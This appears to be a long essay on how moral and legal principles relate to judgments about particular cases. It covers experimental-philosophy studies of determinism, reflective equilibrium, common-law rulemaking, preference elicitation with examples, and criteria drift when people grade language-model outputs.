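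Jonsen and Toulmin's account shows that people with different moral theories can cooperate on practical questions. But it is a recollection by two participants who went on to defend casuistry, so it can't show how often the members agreed, or whether they would have agreed before talking to one another. Sunstein explains how a court can reach a decision without a shared theory, but judges have to reach some decision, and a majority is enough. Prothro and Grigg measured opinions that voters gave separately, so their results are better evidence of what a population already shares, though they can't show what the same voters would have accepted after a year of discussion.

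### The same question in abstract and concrete form

It is cleaner to compare people's answers to the same question when it is posed as a general principle and as a specific case. *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (Nichols and Knobe, 2007) did this with the old philosophical question of whether people can be responsible for their actions if everything they do is the inevitable result of earlier events.

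Students at the University of Utah read about two imaginary universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, human decisions are an exception. More than 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to different questions about responsibility.

One group read that Bill, a man in Universe A, sets fire to his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible. Another group was asked only whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no.

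These answers can't both be right, because if Bill is fully responsible, then at least one person in Universe A can be. Different students answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. But if each group would have answered the other question as the other group did, at least 58% of the students (72 + 86 − 100) would have held incompatible views.

Other researchers have found both kinds of answer outside Utah. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) put the abstract question to people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. Most people in each place said that nobody in such a universe could be fully responsible. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility*, a survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries, participants who read about a particular wrongdoer tended to hold him responsible even if he could not have acted otherwise. The surveys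 differ in too many ways to allow a precise estimate of the gap between answers to abstract and concrete questions.

Dural Özer (2019) repeated Nichols and Knobe's study with some additional conditions and interpreted the results as an interaction between reason and emotion (*A Dual Process Model for Incompatibilist and Compatibilist Folk Intuitions*). Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) organised repeats of 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and about 70% succeeded (*Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*).

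### Emotion, detail or a different question?

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill affected the students' answers. To test this, they kept the question concrete and varied how upsetting the crime was. Some students considered a man who stalks and rapes a stranger, and others a man who cheats on his taxes. Nichols and Knobe report these shares of students who said that the man could be fully responsible:

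| | Universe A: decisions completely caused | Universe B: decisions not completely caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 64% | 95% |
| Tax cheating | 23% | 89% |

Like the rapist, the tax cheat is a particular person, but the share of yes answers about him in Universe A was close to the 14% for the abstract question. Concreteness alone therefore seems to have made little difference, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

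Emotion may prevent people from applying their real view of responsibility, which is the explanation Nichols and Knobe tentatively favour. Or people may normally judge responsibility through their emotional reactions, and the abstract question may elicit a theory they rarely use. Nichols and Knobe compare the abstract question to asking people about the rules of syntax, which would reveal little about how well they speak. To support this second explanation, they cite studies in which people with impaired emotions made bizarre moral judgments.

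The influence of emotion may also be smaller than their results suggest. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, pooled the available studies and concluded that emotional reactions have little effect on beliefs about free will. A rapist also does far more harm than a tax cheat, and some students may have taken "fully responsible" to mean deserving a severe punishment.

Added detail could explain part of the gap. The story about the fire describes what Bill wants, what he knows and how carefully he plans, all of which people normally treat as evidence of responsibility. When Nichols and Knobe shortened the story to a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family, the share who held him responsible fell from 72% to 50%. They had shortened it to check whether students were losing track of Bill living in Universe A. The longer story may have had that effect, or the description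 of his plan may have influenced people. The question also changed, from whether Bill "is" responsible to whether it is "possible" that he is.

People may also have understood the two questions differently. Shaw and Blakey point out that "morally responsible" can mean that an offender deserves to suffer, but people may also call someone responsible because they want to deter others or protect the public. When the researchers explicitly mentioned these other aims, more people answered that determinism rules out responsibility. Someone who says that Bill is responsible may therefore mean that a court should lock him up, while someone answering the abstract question may be thinking about what anyone ultimately deserves. "Completely caused" is also ambiguous. Readers may take it to mean that people's own thoughts make no difference to what they do, and then forget this when they read about Bill's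 elaborate plan.

These explanations are compatible, and the available results don't show how much each contributes. Different readings would mean less real inconsistency than the percentages suggest, whereas emotion or detail could lead people to give conflicting answers to the same question.

### Judges and legal rules

Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, looked for the same effect in law. Both lay people and professional judges sometimes reached one conclusion about a concrete case and the opposite conclusion about the same issue stated abstractly. This happened with broad principles, such as human dignity, and with narrow legal rules.

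Suppose a judge agrees that a landlord may evict any tenant who misses three payments, then refuses to evict a widow who missed three because her pension arrived late. Different readings of the question seem less likely to explain this reversal, because the rule is precise and the judge understands it. The widow's story adds details that the rule leaves out, and it invites sympathy. Struchiner and colleagues found the largest differences among people with high empathy, which suggests that feelings have some influence. But when participants considered both forms of the question, they did not consistently change one answer to match the other.

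If sympathy affects many people in the same way, it could help a panel of judges agree about a case even when they disagree about the rule. Their agreement would then partly reflect how a lawyer told the story.

### Agreement and being right

People can agree and still be wrong. Large majorities of Nichols and Knobe's students gave answers that cannot both be true. More than three-quarters of voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee agreed on a restriction that conflicts with the principle of equality nearly all of them had endorsed. So we can't decide whether to revise the principle or the verdict just by checking which has more support.

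Agreement can be evidence that a judgment is right if there is already some reason to think that people judge well. If eleven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single member would do. These figures hold only if people don't influence one another, which is unlikely for eleven commissioners who spent years in the same meetings.

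## When a principle and a verdict conflict, which should give way?

Someone who holds a principle and a verdict that can't both be right has to change one. Philosophers have worked out a procedure for deciding which. Lawyers face the same problem in practice, because courts often make general rules while deciding particular disputes.

### Adjusting both sides

Goodman (1955) described the procedure for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He thought that people justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the particular inferences they accept, and justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous.

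Rawls developed a similar idea for ethics. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he started from the "considered judgments" that reasonable, informed people make about particular cases when they feel certain and have nothing to gain. They had to reach these judgments without consciously applying a principle, since otherwise the judgments could not test it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called the state in which a person's principles and considered judgments fit together *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", including first principles as well as particular cases.

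Suppose a hospital manager believes that a kidney should go to whichever patient will gain more years of life. She then reads about two patients. Anna would gain 12 years and has waited eight years, while Ben would gain 14 and joined the list last month. Her principle implies that Ben should get the kidney, but she feels sure that Anna should.

The manager could amend the principle so that a long wait decides between patients whose gains are close. Before accepting this, she has to try it on other cases. If Anna would gain 4 years and Ben 20, the amended principle favours Ben. She agrees with that result, so she keeps the amendment for now.

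But suppose she notices that Anna's file includes a photograph of her grandchildren. When she imagines the photograph in Ben's file instead, she prefers Ben. She doesn't think a photograph should matter, so she drops her verdict and keeps the original principle.

Another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that a person settles each conflict by asking what seems most likely to be correct after careful thought. When their principles and judgments fit, they have reached a narrow equilibrium, which is where Goodman's procedure stops. Rawls also expected them to consider rival theories and the arguments for and against each. The manager might read a defence of using a lottery to give every patient an equal chance, and abandon both her principle and her verdict.

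This procedure doesn't say how much a tidy principle is worth compared with a firmly held verdict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built one of the few formal models of it, which scores a combination of theory and commitments roughly like this:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account is how well the theory fits the person's current commitments, systematicity is how much follows from a few principles, and faithfulness is how closely the current commitments match the ones the person started with. The weights a, s and f add up to 1.

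Here are some invented scores for the manager's two options:

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the principle | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Drop the verdict | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the three weights a, s and f are equal, dropping the verdict scores higher than amending the principle, 0.90 to 0.87. If a is 0.3, s is 0.1 and f is 0.6, amending the principle scores higher, 0.96 to 0.92. Two people who start from the same beliefs and follow the same procedure could therefore disagree about which belief to revise if they use different weights.

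A person can also reach equilibrium and be wrong. Stich and Nisbett (1980) gave the example of the gambler's fallacy in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*. Someone may bet on red after a run of black and, when asked, endorse the rule that red becomes more likely after such a run. The rule and the bets agree, but both are mistaken because earlier spins of a fair roulette wheel don't affect later ones. Considering rival theories might correct this mistake, but only if the gambler finds the arguments for them convincing.

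### Reasons to trust the verdict

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write down principles that give the right answer in every case. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others. Each duty always counts in favour of an act that fulfils it, but can be outweighed by the others. Someone should break a promise to meet a friend if that is the only way to prevent a serious accident, but not just because they could do slightly more good elsewhere. Ross thought no formula could rank the duties in advance. In the additive value model, this means we know the attributes and which direction is better for each, but can't fix the weights.

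Ross, though, thought principles were more certain than verdicts. He considered the basic duties self-evident, but thought people could only ever have a probable opinion about what to do overall.

Dancy (2004), in *Ethics Without Principles*, defends a stronger view called *particularism*, which holds that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. He argues that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. If he is right, we can't even say in general whether an attribute counts for or against an act.

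A defender of principles can reply that people should return things to their rightful owner, which covers the stolen book. Dancy can then find another exception, such as an owner who wants a knife back to stab someone, and the defender can add another clause. They disagree about whether this process would ever end.

Even if principles can never cover every case, that doesn't show that people judge the remaining cases correctly. A situation too complicated for any rule can also be too complicated for the person facing it. People who judged the same hard kidney cases repeatedly often changed their answers.

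Hart's argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961) doesn't depend on people having special insight into cases. He imagines a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The people who make it want a quiet park and are thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rulemakers did not foresee this, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts. They have also never decided whether they care more about quiet or about children enjoying their toys, which Hart calls a relative indeterminacy of aim.

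When the rulemakers decide about the toy car, they make their original aim more definite. Their verdict is therefore a constructed preference, and they had no earlier one for it to contradict. A tenant who tells an agent "no ground-floor flats" might be in the same position when the agent offers one with a locked garden. They may have been thinking of noise and burglars, without considering what they would accept in return for a garden.

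This is a good reason to leave some questions open until they arise, but it doesn't mean verdicts should always override principles. A motorcyclist who wants to take a short cut through the park presents the kind of case the rulemakers had in mind. If they let him through out of sympathy, they abandon an aim they had already settled on. Hart also recognised that people need rules they can apply to themselves without waiting for an official to consider each case.

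### Reasons to trust the principle

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that we should discount some verdicts because of where they come from. He discusses two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In one, the bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

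Using brain imaging, Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge produce more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved an aversion to close-up violence while living in small groups, but had no opportunity to evolve a reaction to railway switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a method of killing was available to our ancestors. He therefore gives little weight to the reaction against pushing and more to the general judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

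The evolutionary story is plausible but hard to test, and even if it is true, the aversion may be right. Evolution also gave us eyesight, which we don't distrust for that reason. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Berker objects that the brain scans contribute very little to the conclusion, which depends mostly on Singer's view that physical closeness doesn't matter morally, itself a moral judgment. The general judgment about five deaths may have evolutionary origins too. Singer recognises this difficulty and suggests that this judgment has a more rational basis.

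Huemer (2008) argues in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that emotion, self-interest and culture often distort intuitions about particular acts, and that culture can also distort familiar moral rules. He has more confidence in formal principles, which are rules for how moral judgments must relate to each other that don't specify what is good or bad. For example, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Sympathy and self-interest seem unlikely to make someone believe this.

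But formal principles settle few conflicts by themselves. If the hospital manager prefers Anna to Ben, Ben to Carl and Carl to Anna, Huemer's principle implies that at least one of these verdicts is mistaken, but not which one. To decide, she needs a principle about years of life or waiting times, and his argument gives less support to such principles. People also tend to accept broad principles without thinking of the exceptions, as many voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee seem to have done.

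Defenders of verdicts also reply that people accept many principles because of what those principles imply about cases. Knight points out in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to justify them by some kind of appeal to human judgment. If someone believes that lying is wrong because they have thought of a dozen lies and disapproved of them all, their approval of a harmless lie is the same kind of evidence, so they can't reject it merely because it's a judgment about a case.

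A principle based on many verdicts can still deserve more trust than any one of them, because independent errors partly cancel out. But if the manager saw family photographs with forty files and favoured those patients every time, any principle she drew from the forty verdicts would have the same bias. The reply is also weaker against formal principles, which don't seem to be generalisations from cases.

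### When a court makes a rule from one case

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". In a common-law system, a court can make a rule while settling a dispute, and later courts normally follow it. Many lawyers think this produces better rules because the judge can see how a rule would affect real people.

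Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that judges may make worse rules when they make them while deciding a particular case. A rule covers a whole class of future cases, so the judge has to estimate what those cases will be like. The case in court is vivid and easy to recall, and people tend to overestimate how common such things are, as they do with hurricanes just after one has struck. The judge may also anchor on the case in court and adjust too little when imagining others. And having to decide that case tempts the judge to choose whichever rule gives the right result in it.

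One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper and made it very hard for public officials to win libel cases. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for a libel rule. He notes that no other country adopted theirs in the next forty years, but he doesn't claim that it is wrong.

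In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert blamed a tyre's failure on its design, although the tyre was worn bald and had several poor repairs. The Court responded with a general rule about expert testimony that suited cases with dubious experts like this one, but it had no serious data on how many future experts would be dubious.

Schauer argues that later cases may not correct such mistakes, because those cases are also unrepresentative. People rarely pay for a trial and an appeal when the rule makes the result obvious. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 990 disputes out of 1,000. If people appeal half of the 10 disputes it gets wrong and only 1% of the others, the court will hear 5 cases in which the rule fails and about 10 in which it works. The rule fails 1% of the time, but the judges see it fail in about a third of their cases, and may change it when they should leave it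 alone.

The same process can also keep a bad rule in place. If the rule is clear, lawyers will advise most of the people it harms to settle, and courts will rarely get to reconsider it. Schauer therefore predicts that courts will change some good rules too readily and keep some bad ones too long. Without data, we can't tell which mistake is more common.

Schauer presents his cases only as evidence that the distortion can happen, and admits that they may themselves be unrepresentative. The psychological experiments he relies on do not compare the rules judges write when they have a case before them to the rules they write without one. He also accepts that legislators respond to vivid cases, as they did when they named a law about sex offenders after Megan, a murdered seven-year-old. His practical suggestions are modest, such as that courts could decide early cases on narrow grounds and wait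 to make a general rule until they have seen more.

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, largely accepts this advice, but replies that judges have to look up earlier decisions and compare the facts, which reminds them of other people a rule might affect. This should help if the earlier cases are varied, though a collection of appeals may contain too many unusual disputes. Sherwin offers no data either.

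### Courts and legislatures

Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* compares the biases of courts with those of legislatures. It describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people decided whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board. Those who read good things about his character were more likely to side with him. They also changed their view on whether an internet bulletin board is like a newspaper, a similarity that would give him more protection. Their sympathy for him affected the general judgment that was supposed to help decide the case.

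This is also a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a person may unconsciously adjust a principle to fit their verdict and then think the principle independently supports the verdict.

Trials also focus attention on individuals. Rachlinski argues that this leads courts to put too much blame on people's character and too little on their circumstances. Legislatures are more used to considering costs and social trends, but they may not foresee how people will use a law. For example, Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, but prosecutors and private parties later used it in many other kinds of disputes.

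Legislatures can also fit a law too closely to the case that prompted it. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes in Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls. Congress responded with a law that made companies and landowners pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, even if they had taken reasonable care. The law suited Love Canal, where many families lived on the site and a single solvent company had dumped the waste. At many other sites, some of the companies were insolvent, and the solvent ones had to pay the insolvent ones' share. The law's strict cleanup standards were also wasteful on land where nobody lived.

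Rachlinski compares this with overfitting in statistics, where an equation matches the original data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Courts can make the same mistake, but he thinks their limited powers help contain it. They can usually only award money or order a particular party to do something. They also see the same problem from different sides, as when a consumer sues a credit card company over a misleading offer and, in another case, the company sues a consumer for not paying. Other courts can ignore a foolish decision or follow a better one.

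Rachlinski concludes that neither legislatures nor courts are better at making law overall. Legislatures seem better suited to long-standing problems such as tobacco, which require weighing a lot of research and competing interests. Courts may do better with sudden disasters, because they have long experience of sorting accidents into useful categories. This reverses the usual division of labour, since legislatures tend to respond to disasters. Rachlinski supports his proposal with psychological research and selected examples, but does not compare how well the resulting laws worked.

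### Facts about error, and what justifies a judgment

Some of these disagreements are about how often people make mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and someone's verdicts are wrong in 1 case in 10 while their principle is wrong in 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, only the verdict will be wrong in 9.9% of cases (0.1 × 0.99), and only the principle will be wrong in 0.9% (0.9 × 0.01). So when the two conflict, the principle will be right about 92% of the time.

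But philosophers look for counterexamples where a principle seems likely to fail. If the principle fails in half of those cases and the verdict is wrong in 10%, the verdict alone will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of them and the principle alone in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, so the verdict will be right in 90% of conflicts. Whether to trust a principle or a verdict can therefore depend on how someone found the case.

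Schauer, Sherwin and Rachlinski disagree mainly about quantities like these. Researchers could measure how typical appealed cases are, or ask some judges to write a rule after one vivid case and others after a representative sample. They would still need to agree on what counts as a good result, which is sometimes fairly easy. With expert testimony, for instance, they could check how often a rule excludes sound science. Experiments could also help settle whether sympathy distorts judgments of cases more than it distorts formal principles.

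Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Singer and a critic could agree on how the aversion to pushing the stranger evolved and still disagree about whether that origin is a reason to ignore the aversion. Some philosophers treat certain intuitions as directly justified, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of reflective equilibrium consider even their firmest starting points open to revision. Counting errors cannot settle this, because the two sides would first have to agree on which judgments were correct.

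The calculation above assumes that a correct answer existed before anyone gave a verdict. In Hart's toy car example, there was no such answer if the rulemakers had never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. In that case, they can't be mistaken about what they wanted, though they can still make a choice that they or the children later regret.

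## Does seeing concrete cases help people state what they want in general?

Hart's rulemakers made their general aim more definite only when a toy car arrived at the park. People can also use cases this way on purpose, as a tenant does by viewing a few flats before telling an agent what they want. Judging cases is then a step towards stating a general preference, and people can go back and forth between judging cases and revising what they've stated.

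### What an example can add

Examples can remind people of attributes they have forgotten. Viewing a dark flat might remind a tenant that they care about light, much as a fuller list reminded the business students of objectives they had left out.

Examples also show the range available on each attribute, and sensible weights depend on that range. Suppose a tenant expects rents from £900 to £1,400 and gives weights of 0.5 to rent, 0.3 to commute and 0.2 to quiet. After some viewings, they learn that every suitable flat costs between £1,000 and £1,250. The range is half as wide, so if they value each pound as before, the weight on rent should fall by half to 0.25. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights become 0.33 for rent, 0.40 for commute and 0.27 for quiet. The commute now has the largest weight, although the tenant's tastes haven't changed.

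Finally, examples expose trade-offs. A tenant can ask for somewhere cheap, central and quiet without noticing that these may conflict. After seeing several flats that each meet only two of these criteria, they will have to think about which one to give up.

Only this last benefit clearly requires seeing whole cases, since a checklist could remind the tenant about light and a table of local rents could show the range.

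### Seeing the levels before choosing

Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tested whether seeing a list of attribute levels first makes people's choices less sensitive to irrelevant circumstances. In the first of four experiments, students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. Beforehand, some read only that a backpack's construction affects its comfort. Others also read details such as that packs can be canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber, and that exposed stitching can chafe. The lists didn't describe either backpack.

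The researchers then tried to influence the choice. In the backpack experiment, they put pictures in the corners of the page, either clouds to suggest comfort or dollar bills to suggest price. In the second experiment, students imagined they had booked two beach holidays and said either which they would cancel or which they would keep. In the third, some students chose between hotels A and B, while others also saw a hotel C that was worse than B but not clearly worse than A. Adding such an option tends to make B more popular. The fourth experiment repeated the third, but students wrote their own lists of levels instead of reading one.

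| What the researchers varied | Option counted | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds → dollar bills | Cheaper backpack | 11% → 47% | 29% → 7% |
| Cancel → keep | Holiday with no extremes | 44% → 64% | 60% → 64% |
| Hotel C absent → present | Hotel B | 55% → 79% | 82% → 75% |
| Hotel C absent → present, own lists | Hotel B | 56% → 76% | 58% → 61% |

All four influences significantly affected students without a list, but none significantly affected students with one. The groups were small, and a rough calculation suggests that the reduction in the second or fourth experiment, taken alone, could be due to chance. But the effect was smaller among students with a list in every experiment, so the lists probably did help.

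The lists may also have changed people's preferences. When there was no hotel C, 82% of students who had read a list chose hotel B, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. That difference is bigger than the one hotel C made. Carlson and Bond acknowledge that they can't say whether the preferences people expressed after seeing a list were better in an absolute sense.

These experiments are also only indirect evidence that cases help people make general statements. Students read lists of separate attribute levels and then judged whole options, so a little general thinking made their judgments of cases steadier. Carlson and Bond suggest that people reading a list automatically form opinions such as "I like nylon" and use them later. In both hotel experiments, the lists had no detectable effect on students' ratings of how important the attributes were.

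An older experiment by Wright and Kriewall, which Carlson and Bond describe, addresses the question more directly. It used a survey to predict which colleges high-school students would apply to a year later. Before the survey, some students received a list of college features and some sample profiles, thought about what they wanted, and made a practice choice. Models built from the survey answers predicted applications more accurately for these students than for the others. But their preparation included more than the sample profiles, so the improvement can't be attributed to the profiles alone.

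Judging attributes one at a time may also affect later judgments of cases. In *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, Oliveira and Dias surveyed over 200 people about cars that run on alternative fuels. Participants chose between whole cars, then gave their preferences attribute by attribute, then chose between cars again. The rankings implied by the first and last sets of choices differed significantly. Participants may have learned what they wanted, but Oliveira and Dias point out that answers can also change during a survey because people get used to the questions or get tired. Since everyone did the attribute task, the change in rankings doesn't show which of these happened.

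### Criticising flats instead of filling in a form

Most property websites first ask users for their general preferences in a form. In *example critiquing*, the program instead shows a few options and the user says what is wrong with them, for example that a flat is too far from the university. In each round, the program turns the criticism into a general preference, adds it to its record of what the user wants, and shows new options.

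In *Evaluating Preference-based Search Tools*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) compared example critiquing with a form among people looking for student housing. They measured decision accuracy, the share of people who, after looking through everything available, still preferred the option they had found. Accuracy was almost three times as high with example critiquing, which took only slightly more effort than the form.

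The choice of examples also mattered. A program that shows only the best matches for the preferences someone has already stated may never remind them of the others. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, the same researchers added options designed to bring out unstated preferences. If a user hadn't said whether they wanted a private bathroom, for instance, the program might show a flat that would suit them very well if they did. These suggestions increased decision accuracy from 45% to 80%.

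These studies used another case judgment as the standard, so they can't detect anything that people overlooked both times. A student who didn't think about damp while using the program could easily overlook it again when reading the full list. Still, reading the full list gave people a much better chance of noticing what they had missed than being asked whether they were satisfied.

### Trying a program before specifying it

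Software developers face a similar choice when clients can't say exactly what they want. They can write a detailed specification first, or build a rough working version (a prototype) and let people react to it. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared these approaches by having seven teams develop the same small program, four by writing a specification and three by building a prototype.

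The final products performed about equally well, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and used 45% less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but had somewhat less functionality and handled errors less well. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs that were easier to integrate.

With only seven teams, differences in ability could explain part of this. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who tries a prototype will soon notice a confusing menu but may never type in input that makes the program crash. People writing a specification have to ask what the program should do with bad input, even if they haven't seen any.

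### How grading changes the criteria

Developers who build products on language models (AI systems that generate text) now have this problem on a large scale. A model may produce thousands of answers, and developers need criteria to check them automatically. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners try to write such criteria.

The standard task was to check a language model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to use a tool that suggested criteria, such as a word limit. They marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks. Seven participants began with criteria and two began by grading.

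Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they noticed new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two had a rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

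One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. A researcher measuring test-retest reliability would have counted this consistency as evidence of reliable judgment.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading would have settled the criteria, because participants changed them in response to this particular model's outputs, and a new model would make new mistakes. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more essays.

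The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is, because it included only nine volunteers in a single session. It also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without grading anything. Extra thinking time may not help much by itself, though, since a week of reflection barely improved the internship students' lists of objectives.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two steps more clearly. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three requests to a language model, such as one for weight-loss advice, participants first wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers and revised or added criteria.

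Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers call potentially harmful, after reading an answer that recommended them. Other new criteria described something an answer already did. After reading an answer that began by saying a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should give the verdict right away. None of the dietitians' original criteria were about layout or ease of understanding. After reading the answers, they each wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

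The experts and the other participants also became more alike in what they asked for. This may reflect the fact that they had all just read the same three answers, rather than a discovery of what makes a good answer. Szymanski and colleagues also gave the task to five language models, and the models' criteria came to match features of the answers too. The models had no weight-loss or teaching goals of their own, so criteria can converge in this way without anyone having found out what they want.

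### Tools for refining criteria

Recent tools are designed to make better use of this back and forth. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports one of the few controlled comparisons. Sixteen university students each wrote instructions telling a language model which comments to remove, once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews, using a different tool each time.

The simpler tool let students edit the instructions and test them on comments they made up. The fuller tool generated borderline comments and asked students to explain what was wrong with the model's decisions. It then showed them similar comments to label and suggested changes to the instructions. After ten minutes with a tool, students labelled 20 real comments they hadn't seen. The researchers then checked whether the model made the same decisions when it followed each student's instructions.

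| | Simpler tool | Fuller tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on fresh comments (F1 score) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Average length of instructions | 81 words | 111 words |
| Average number of policy statements | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Students who put examples in their instructions | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, where 1 is perfect. Its improvement was statistically significant. The number of policy statements hardly changed, so students seem to have clarified their rules mostly by adding examples and exceptions.

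Students may have written better instructions because they saw more varied comments, or because the fuller tool suggested wording. The study doesn't show which, since the simpler tool offered neither. The students also labelled the fresh comments after using the tools, so if the borderline comments had made someone more tolerant of insults, their instructions and labels would both have become more tolerant and still have agreed.

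A simulation by Lee and Kahng avoids this second problem by replacing the students with simulated users whose policies never changed. The model's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52 after one round of examples and revision, and to 0.59 after seven. These users had nothing to learn about their own preferences, so the whole gain came from expressing a fixed policy better. Real people are less consistent, but the simulation shows that examples can improve a general statement without changing what anyone wants.

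*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which compares records such as CVs in pairs, scores them, and then derives general criteria that the user can edit. Twelve people who tested an early version tended to discover their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Eight experts who tried the finished version quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. The tool saves them work, but they may also be accepting plausible criteria that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

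People can also improve their criteria without relying mainly on examples. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that compares a person's marking scheme with a general standard for good marking schemes. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used the tool produced better marking schemes than those who received simpler feedback. A language model scored the schemes, but the researchers checked its scores against two experts' judgments. However, a clear and well-organised marking scheme can still omit what its author cares about most.

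### Better understanding or a closer fit?

The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that an occasional common noun did no harm, or they may have got used to a model that kept making the same mistake. Either would have led them to the same relaxed rule.

The second possibility deserves serious consideration because people's general statements in the babyfacedness experiments depended partly on which faces the researchers had shown them.

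The most obvious test is to try the revised criteria on new cases. Suppose a tenant's original criteria match their verdicts on six of the ten flats they have viewed, and the tenant revises the criteria until they match all ten verdicts. On another ten flats, the original criteria match six verdicts and the revised ones match seven. Only one of the four extra matches carried over to new flats, and the other three came from fitting the criteria to the first ten.

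But if the first ten flats changed the tenant's standards, the verdicts on the next ten will reflect the new standards. Researchers can check for this by asking people to judge some of the same cases again later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses this approach with people who rated research ideas in two waves. If someone's rating of the repeated ideas falls from 6 to 5, the researchers add a point to that person's other ratings in the second wave. This correction removes the effect of a change in standards, but doesn't show which standard was better.

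Changing the order of the examples would test more directly whether the first ones have too much influence. One group of tenants could see mostly noisy flats first, and another mostly dark ones. If they are learning what they want, the two groups' criteria should become more similar as they view more flats. If the first few flats have a lasting effect, one group will keep emphasising noise and the other light. Ideally, each group would see its own random sample of flats, because people who all see the same forty might agree only because they have fitted their criteria to those forty. A further group should spend the same time revising their criteria without seeing any flats.

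Even these tests assume that people have stable preferences to discover. If a tenant had no view about light before seeing a dark flat, the order of viewings could shape a preference that they sincerely hold from then on. In that case, the researcher could return after a year's tenancy, show the tenant both sets of criteria and the flats on which the two sets give different results, and ask which set they would use next time.

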